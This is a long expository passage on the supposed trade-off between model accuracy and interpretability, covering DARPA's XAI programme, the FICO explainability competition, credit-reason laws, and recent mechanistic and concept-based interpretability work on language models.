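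The result that bears most directly on the strategy of explaining black boxes comes from Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They ask what a person who already knows a model's prediction for one case learns from an explanation of it. Their test has three steps:

1. List every model that the person considers possible and that makes this prediction.
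2. Cross out those that would not have produced this explanation.
3. Check whether the models that remain allow fewer patterns of predictions on other cases than the original list did.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any depth, and informative when the person knows that the tree is shallow. Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. If a model can be arbitrarily irregular, someone who knows that $1,000 less debt would reverse a loan refusal can't infer that $2,000 less would too.

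The proofs allow for extremely irregular models, and a trained model may be much more regular. But the person then needs evidence that it is, which Günther and colleagues suggest supplying with the explanation. They think the problem matters less for debugging than for legal or safety-critical decisions.

They also conjecture that only a model that is already simple can have useful explanations of this kind for every case. Ribeiro and colleagues had tested LIME's faithfulness and found that it identified more than 90% of the features that mattered, but the models in that test were simple ones, logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any one prediction.

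## How research programmes, competitions and regulation took up the assumption

Breiman based his conclusion about accuracy and simplicity on results from particular datasets. Fifteen years later, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, took a similar conclusion as its starting point. In its August 2016 call for proposals on making learned models explainable, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It named deep learning and decision trees as the two extremes and cited no evidence.

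### DARPA's programme and its chart

DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One was an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and the other was an operator who has to decide when to use an autonomous vehicle. It suggested three strategies for helping them:

- **Deep explanation:** change a neural network so that it learns features with recognisable meanings, or train a second network to produce explanations.
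- **Interpretable models:** develop methods that learn more structured models. One of DARPA's examples was a method for learning rule lists that Rudin had helped to invent.
- **Model induction:** probe a black box and fit an approximate, explainable model to its behaviour, as LIME does.

DARPA thought interpretable models were worth pursuing "even if their performance is less than optimal", so before anyone had done the research, it expected them to be less accurate.

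The day after the call came out, the programme's manager, David Gunning, showed prospective bidders a chart in slides also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The vertical axis is accuracy and the horizontal axis is explainability. Neural networks are at the top left, decision trees at the bottom right, and random forests and other methods in between. The programme aimed to make models more explainable without making them less accurate.

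The chart was not based on data, and Gunning's slides label its explainability axis "notional". Three years later, Gunning and Aha again called the graph notional in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Turek still used the word in 2021 when, as programme manager, he presented the programme's results in *Explainable AI (XAI)*.

Rudin objects that the chart's axes have no units and that nobody could say which experiment would produce it. A fair experiment would have to do more than compare CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018. The chart also seems to be drawn for a fixed dataset, but analysts usually use a first model to find faults in the data, then correct them and train again. In Rudin's project on New York's manholes, such corrections improved the predictions significantly, while changing the algorithm made a difference of at most 1%.

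### What DARPA paid for and what it found

DARPA expected to fund 8 to 12 teams, each at $800,000 to $2 million a year. It chose 11, plus a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. At the expected rates, the 11 would have cost $35 million to $88 million over four years.

Most of the teams worked with neural networks. A team led from the University of Texas at Dallas stayed closest to the older tradition by using a family of probabilistic logic models that includes decision trees, but it applied them to recognising activities in video and text. The other test problems that Gunning and Aha list include answering questions about photographs, detecting pedestrians, simulated driving and the strategy game StarCraft II. None of these problems used tabular data, such as records of patients or borrowers. The claim in the chart was about machine learning in general, but DARPA mostly funded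 work on problems where readable models are much less accurate.

DARPA gradually softened its wording. In 2016 it wrote that there is an inherent tension between performance and explainability, and in 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be" one. When the programme ended in 2021, its managers wrote that it had assumed such a tension, and they thought this assumption was consistent with the research of the time. But they also reported evidence that explainability can improve performance.

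Some of that evidence comes from guided zoom, a method that checks whether the parts of a picture behind a network's decision resemble the evidence it relied on in training. Turek reports that guided zoom raised a network's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. A method designed for explanation can therefore make a network more accurate, but the network remains a black box, and the result doesn't show that a readable model could match its accuracy. DARPA's term "explainability" covered both readable models and black boxes with explanations attached, which makes it easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

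The programme tested about 12,700 people, who preferred systems that gave explanations. The explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. In one study, radiologists used example images to understand a system for detecting collapsed lungs. They became better at predicting the system's output than at predicting whether the patient had the condition.

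DARPA had also hoped for a computer model of human explanation that could predict which explanations would work. The managers conceded that this was too ambitious, and the psychology team produced descriptive models instead.

### How the claim spread

Versions of the chart predate DARPA's programme. *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, a popular 2013 textbook by Gareth James and colleagues, plots interpretability against flexibility, the range of patterns a model can fit. James and colleagues warn that a less flexible method often predicts better, because a flexible one may fit coincidences in the training data. Someone who remembers only the chart could easily take "flexible" to mean "accurate".

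In 2018 Rudin wrote that every recent review she knew of implied that accuracy and interpretability generally conflict. Crook and colleagues, who disagree with her about much else, also found that authors often assume this trade-off. Nobody seems to have counted the papers that state it or traced the claim from one paper to the next, so these are the impressions of people who know the field well.

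*Position* (2026) used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed new methods, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found 128, or 0.7%, that included some evaluation with people. It may have missed some because it first searched for terms such as "user experiment". Even so, researchers seldom test whether people understand their explanations, so they have little basis for ranking models by explainability.

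Some surveys did add qualifications. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of other surveys, notes that whether complex models are more accurate depends on the data.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two camps, one that thinks the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is real and one that thinks it is uncommon in practice. They disagree about the models' relative accuracy, but both assume that some types, such as shallow trees, are inherently easier to explain than others. That assumption has been tested much less than accuracy has. In two experiments that did test it, users saw a much less gradual trade-off than the usual curve shows.

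Experts also disagree on how to rank models by interpretability. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) put groups of decision trees towards the interpretable end of their chart, though Breiman had given forests of such trees an F for interpretability. They say their ranking is subjective and that readers should not take it "as gospel".

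The chart's vertical axis is expressivity, which is close to what the textbook calls flexibility. This makes the chart easier to defend, since a model restricted to simple patterns can fit fewer patterns. But it also makes the chart less useful for choosing a model, because extra expressivity improves predictions only if the data contain patterns that the simpler model misses.

Grote and Buchholz write in *Shaking up the dogma* that they know of no proof of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though philosophers and computer scientists often take it for granted. They cite the paper by Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy as an example of this assumption, but in that paper's analysis, requiring interpretability can improve accuracy when data are scarce.

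### The FICO competition

In 2018 FICO, the credit-scoring company where Hoadley had built his Fat Scorecard, ran an explainable machine learning competition with Google and several universities. Entrants received anonymised records of about 10,000 people who had applied to borrow against their homes, with 23 features for each. The organisers asked entrants to train a black box model to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and then to explain the model.

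Rudin's team at Duke University found that it didn't need a black box. In a 2019 article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin report that the best black box and the best interpretable model differed in accuracy by about one percentage point, which was within sampling error. Both kinds of model classify somewhat over 70% of these applicants correctly, while always guessing the more common outcome is right about half the time.

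The team submitted a model that groups related features into small scores, such as one for late payments, and combines those into an overall risk. An online tool let users edit an applicant's details and see how each score changed.

The official judges considered how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who couldn't see the model's prediction, and how long the explanations took to read. After the deadline, the organisers decided not to let judges use interactive tools, and the Duke team did not win. FICO ran its own evaluation and gave the team a separate award for going beyond the competition's requirements.

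Rudin and Radin see the competition's rules as a sign of how deeply people held the assumption. They also describe an audience at a machine learning conference that had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of killing the patient and a robot that had a 2% risk but could not explain itself. All but one person chose the robot. Rudin and Radin point out that nobody offered the audience an accurate robot that people could understand, and they ask why the robot had to be a black box.

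The winning team, from IBM Research, used a method that learns short sets of if-then rules and that IBM describes as directly interpretable. The instructions assumed a black box, but entrants could still submit readable models and win with them. The small gap in accuracy is what one would expect from noisy tabular data with meaningful features, and it is little evidence about the gap for photographs or text.

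### Laws that ask for reasons

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. Saying only that an applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

A scorecard makes this easy. One method that the official commentary on Regulation B accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each characteristic with the average for all applicants. Take the invented scorecard from earlier, where more points mean more risk, and an applicant who missed a payment, rents her home, has few debts and recently changed jobs:

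| Characteristic | Her points | Average (invented) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 3 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| Same employer for five years | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Rents a home | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Debts above half of yearly income | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The lender reads the reasons from the top, starting with the missed payment, then time with her employer, then renting. In a neural network, the effect of a missed payment may depend on everything else in the application, so the lender needs a post hoc method to pick the reasons, and different methods may pick different ones.

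The law gave lenders a reason to keep scorecards, and Hoadley had told Breiman that some of Fair, Isaac's models needed approval from lawyers and regulators. But scorecards are also cheap and familiar, and they may predict as well as the alternatives, so it is hard to tell how much of their continued use is due to the law.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not require lenders to use simple models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, stated in 2022 that a lender can't use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for not giving reasons for an adverse decision. It added in 2023 that the reasons must be specific even when they don't appear on the standard form. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation.

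The duty also requires fairly little explanation. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how it counted against the applicant. It must also name a factor that affected the decision even if that factor's connection with repaying a loan is unclear. A refused applicant therefore learns about as much as a doctor who saw MYCIN's tetracycline rule without the medical reason for it.

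The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also calls for explanations, and it restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Rudin complained in 2018 that the regulation did not require an interpretable model, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate or complete.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how automated decisions must be explained. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessment had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. On this view, a counterfactual could explain a black box's decision, whereas publishing a model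 would not be sufficient by itself.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it and its main elements. The Act does not require a particular kind of model. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them, including those for credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest.

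Rudin has proposed a stricter rule for some high-stakes decisions, under which no organisation could use a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. Her weaker alternative would make any organisation that introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem, so their accuracy would at least be measured instead of assumed. Neither the American credit rules nor the AI Act contains such a requirement.

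### Whether the choice depends on values

When the most accurate model really is unreadable, someone has to choose between accuracy and readability. Many philosophers hold that this choice depends on moral or social values, because each option risks a different kind of harm. A less accurate diagnostic model leads to more wrong diagnoses, while an opaque one is harder for doctors to oversee.

Grote and Buchholz argue that facts about the task can sometimes settle the choice between accuracy and interpretability without appeal to moral values. On their definition, a trade-off exists only if two goals conflict and neither option is clearly better overall. With good tabular features, one model may achieve both goals. In other cases, one goal plainly matters more. Their example is AlphaFold, a neural network system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists do not yet understand how proteins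 fold, but they can treat its predictions as hypotheses to test by experiment, so for now they should prefer the most accurate model.

Their example for tabular data is weaker. They describe COMPAS as a complex machine learning model that three rules can replace, but Rudin considers COMPAS secret rather than complex.

Medical images are a harder case. Grote and Buchholz point to a network that compares parts of a mammogram with typical examples it has learned and is nearly as accurate as the best models. If any gap in accuracy remains, a hospital still has to decide whether clearer reasons are worth some extra errors, which looks like a question of values. Grote and Buchholz accept that some cases may have no purely factual solution.

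The stakes also depend on why people want an interpretable model. *Disciplining Deliberation* points out that they seldom want one for its own sake. A hospital that wants to find faults like the asthma rule needs to inspect the whole model, but a borrower who wants to know why a bank refused her a loan may need only a few true statements about her own case.

### Wasted effort or a real need

Rudin thinks the assumption did harm because it led many researchers to give up on readable models without trying, and universities then trained a generation in deep learning but not in interpretable methods. Software likewise offered little for building interpretable models. The FICO competition's instructions and the apparent lack of data behind DARPA's chart both fit this account.

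Rudin also notes that a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy. That incentive would favour black boxes even if nobody believed they were more accurate. Work on readable models continued while DARPA was planning and running its programme, producing Caruana's additive models, CORELS and RiskSLIM. DARPA's call included interpretable models as one of its three strategies.

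The other reading is that researchers turned to explaining black boxes because they had to. Deep networks had outperformed every interpretable method on images and language, and people were going to use them. Crook and colleagues defend the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability only as a claim about some real-world tasks. They add that methods which look inside a network can be more faithful to it than methods which only compare inputs with outputs. On some tests, certain methods for highlighting the important parts of an image respond to what the network has learned, while others fail.

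The two readings mostly concern different kinds of data. DARPA had good reason to fund explanations for systems that interpret video, but a lender had much less reason to start with a black box. Both would have drawn the same conclusion from a chart that ranked types of model without mentioning the data.

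## Interpretability research on neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability reject the idea that nobody can understand a neural network with billions of weights, which would be true if people could understand only small models. They try to work out what computations a trained network performs by studying its weights and activity, instead of fitting a readable surrogate model to its outputs.

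Michie expected an expert to understand a tree by reading it, so a long tree was a problem. Mechanistic interpretability assumes instead that a model can be very large as long as people can identify its parts and test what each one does. Programmers treat large programs this way. They can't keep a million lines of code in mind, but they can find the function that sorts a list and check it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets four requirements for a mechanistic explanation of a behaviour:

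- **Localized:** it points to particular variables and pathways inside the network.
- **Compositional:** it describes how they work together.
- **Predictive:** it holds for new examples.
- **Testable by intervention:** changing the variables changes the behaviour as the explanation implies.

People could understand a decision tree without intervening on it, because they could read what each test does. The units of a neural network have no labels. A researcher may notice that a unit is active whenever a text mentions Paris, but she has to switch the unit off to learn whether it affects the network's output.

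Craven found in the 1990s that single units rarely correspond to single concepts, so they are often poor building blocks for an explanation. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have units by storing them as overlapping patterns. One way to address this is to replace some of the network's layers with a more readable component trained to imitate them, then trace the steps that lead to a single output. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* applies this method to an 18-layer language model. Because the component is a surrogate, the traced steps may partly describe the component and not the original layers.

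Researchers have made progress, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most detailed analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. The AI company Anthropic still introduces its research in this field by saying that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally.

### Splitting a language model's weights into parts

In May 2026 researchers led from Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a method that divides up the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The model predicts the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. The method works roughly like this:

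1. **Write each matrix of weights as a sum of simple pieces.** Each piece detects one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. In symbols, *W* ≈ Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ, where *v*ᵢ is the pattern that piece *i* detects and *u*ᵢ is the pattern it adds. The team allowed 38,912 pieces for 24 matrices.
2. **Estimate which pieces matter for each token.** A second network gives every piece a score from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (the model needs it).
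3. **Switch off the pieces that supposedly don't matter.** The program does this fully or partly, in many combinations. It picks some at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible.
4. **Adjust the pieces and the scores.** The aim is to keep the model's output the same while counting as few pieces as possible as necessary. The program then repeats the process.

The combinations in step 3 guard against overlooking pieces whose effects cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to a total and another subtracts 5, switching both off changes nothing, so a simple test would miss both. Switching off only one changes the total and reveals their effects.

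The finished decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. To find out how much of the model's behaviour these pieces explain, the team ran the model with different sets of them switched on. Loss is the average of −log(probability given to the actual next token), so a lower loss is better, and the third column converts it back into a typical probability:

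| What is switched on | Loss | Typical probability of the actual next token | Equivalent share of the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82% |
| The pieces that matter, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 5.8% | 27% |
| Only pieces that score above 0.1 | 2.95 | 5.2% | 11% |
| Only pieces that score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8% |

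The 11% means those pieces predict no better than the original model did after 11% of its training. Most of the improvement in training comes early, so a small increase in loss can undo most of the later progress. The selected pieces therefore reproduce much of the model's ordinary behaviour but miss whatever it gained from the remaining 89% of its training.

The decomposition also failed under a search for damaging combinations. The model's text still made some sense after 20 steps of search, but after 160 steps its predictions bore almost no relation to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable.

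The researchers also tested some individual pieces. Language models of this type have attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Based on their weights, two pieces in one layer appeared to work together to direct attention to the most recent tokens. When the researchers switched off pieces of the relevant kind one at a time, attention to recent tokens fell greatly for only one of these two. Removing the interaction between the two had this effect in several heads at once, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of the mechanism.

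Another pair of pieces responds to "it" followed by a verb such as "is" or "seems", but the pair also links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The obvious label therefore makes the pair sound more selective than it is.

To check more broadly whether the pieces have coherent meanings, the team showed a language model several texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The pieces did about as well as the parts that some competing methods find. This doesn't test whether seeing the pieces helps people understand the model they come from, but the team did use what they had learned to edit by hand how that model predicts emoticons.

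### Networks with very few connections

Researchers can train a network to be easier to interpret, rather than trying to interpret an ordinary one afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models. They trained the models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many units.

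They measured readability by the size of the circuit, the part of the network that a task needs:

1. Choose a simple task with two possible answers. In one of the 20 tasks, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, whichever opened it.
2. Remove as many units as possible, fixing each removed unit at its average activity. Stop when the loss on the task would rise above 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.
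3. Count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining units, and average the counts over the tasks.

By this measure, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task, so the network was relying on the circuit.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A person can hold the whole circuit in mind, so it meets even the older standard of interpretability, although the network around it is far too large for that.

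A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should lower this average. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The full model failed on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation had predicted a mistake nobody had looked for, which is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label.

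Gao and colleagues analyzed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The researchers also knew which task they were trying to explain, and they thought the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without that knowledge because its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that many single nonzero weights in sparse models can also be explained individually, a far larger share than in an ordinary model.

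Whether capability and readability moved together depended on what the researchers changed:

| Change to the network | Prediction | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |

The first row shows the familiar trade-off. The second contradicts the idea that a larger model must be harder to understand, because a wider network spreads the same number of connections across more units, so each unit has fewer.

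But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, so anyone with a fixed amount of computing still has to give up a great deal of capability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable ones. They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In an early test, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two. Changing the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to use the other type.

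### Language models with named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first scores a list of named concepts, then makes its prediction from those scores alone, often with a linear formula. This resembles the readable models of earlier decades, except that a neural network supplies the features. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models designed to be readable used to be mostly simple ones, such as linear and additive models, which could not handle complex language tasks.

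Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, make the boldest claim for such designs. They write that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design", and that their language models match equivalent opaque ones without any compromise. They count a model as interpretable for a person if it meets three requirements:

- The model and the person mean the same thing by each concept. If an object becomes larger, for instance, the model's score for "size" should rise.
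- The prediction depends only on the concepts. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should make no difference.
- The model combines the concepts in a way that the person can reason about.

A model that meets these requirements loses any information that its concepts leave out. Barbiero and colleagues therefore add a second component, called the residual:

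prediction = readable function of the concepts + residual

The residual can use anything in the input, so it could take over from the readable function. To prevent this, the readable function is trained separately, and the residual learns only what that function gets wrong. The training also encourages the full model to respond to a change in a concept exactly as the readable function would.

Their results support a narrower claim than "match". They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better. With concepts alone, perplexity was more than ten times that of the opaque model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and their own design came closest to the opaque model. When they switched off its residual, it did about as badly as the model with concepts alone. The experiment therefore shows that a network can include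 a readable component without predicting much worse, but not that the readable component itself predicts well.

The residual is also hard to reconcile with the second requirement, because its purpose is to let things other than the concepts affect the prediction. Barbiero and colleagues still credit their model with meeting the requirement, apparently because switching off the residual recovers a model that meets it. On the third requirement, they say that no human could process a rule with a thousand conditions, but they accept a linear formula over 623 concepts. They argue that formal properties like this don't need testing with users. In the apartment experiments, though, eight coefficients were too many for members of the public to work with.

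The models were small, with four layers and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, and were trained on a collection of simple stories. The opaque model had 4.2 million parameters and the new design had 6.0 million, so the comparison slightly favours the new design. Barbiero and colleagues say they were not trying to set benchmark records.

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has tried a similar idea at a much larger scale. In February 2026 it released *Steerling-8B*, a language model with about eight billion parameters. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. An automated system labelled the model's training text with more than 33,000 concepts, from broad themes such as sport to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting.

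The model's score for each possible next token is a sum of contributions from concepts plus a residual. For example, the score for "goal" might be 3.2, with 2.1 from "football", 0.4 from "match reports" and 0.7 from the residual (these numbers are invented). A user can lower the contribution from "football" and know in advance how the total will change.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized opaque models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In larger versions, the penalty from the concept layer did not grow, and measures of interpretability improved, including how accurately the model recognises concepts and how much of its prediction goes through them.

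Guide Labs' work is the best evidence so far that a language model can become more capable and more readable at once, but only in a limited sense of "readable". Its researchers do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The sum shows how much "football" contributed to the next token, but not how the network identified the text as being about football, which takes most of its layers. In the soybean data, a person had made the equivalent judgement before any model was given the case.

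A concept's name may also be incomplete. Guide Labs' researchers give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. A user could predict exactly how changing this variable would affect the score and still be wrong about what it represents.

Barbiero and colleagues examined how many of Steerling-8B's named concepts affect its predictions, leaving out about 101,000 unnamed concepts the model had also learned. Around 500 named concepts accounted for nearly all of the dependence they measured, and they concede that even 500 are hard for a person to inspect. Limiting the model to 16 concepts at a time made its predictions worse.

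### Whether labelled parts add up to an understood whole

Someone could know what every part of a network does and still not understand the network. The chess master had this problem with Quinlan's tree, even though each of its tests had an exact meaning. A network's parts are harder to interpret because their labels are guesses made after training, and there are more of them. Goodfire's small language model uses about 205 parts for a single token, whereas the whole chess tree had 177 nodes and a reader had to follow only one path through it.

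Gambhir and colleagues distinguish understanding a model's structure from connecting that structure with existing knowledge of the subject. The chess tree had a structure that people could understand, but it did not connect with existing knowledge of chess.

Connections between parts can also mislead. Transformer Circuits Thread describes "interference weights", strong connections between parts that may never be active together. They result from packing many concepts into a limited space. Someone who read the weights and understood both parts would still find a link between them that plays no useful role in the computation.

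Shapiro made the chess problem readable with the help of an expert who could name intermediate concepts. Researchers who study language models have no such expert, so they have to find the intermediate concepts themselves and check that the network uses them, which takes a lot of work. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on part of this work, using 84 partly artificial circuits, in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* The agents showed promise, but reliably checking their explanations remained the main obstacle.

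A neural network may also have no tidy set of concepts to find. Shapiro could rely on a chess player's concepts because people had developed them over centuries of play. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

Many practical questions, however, don't require understanding the whole network. Researchers used the bracket circuit to predict a specific failure while most of the network remained unexplained. A developer who suspects that a model relies on one misleading cue needs to find only the part that responds to it, although a chess master who wants a theory of the endgame needs to understand how the parts fit together.

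Showing that a network does not do something is much harder than showing that it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers often can't tell whether a mechanism they have found is the only one behind a behaviour. Even confirming a mechanism doesn't guarantee that they can control the behaviour. A similar limit appears in Anthropic's work on its Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Transformer Circuits Thread, July 2026) describes a small set of internal representations that Claude can report on and use in reasoning. Much more processing happens outside that set, so someone who read only those representations could easily miss the cause of a behaviour.
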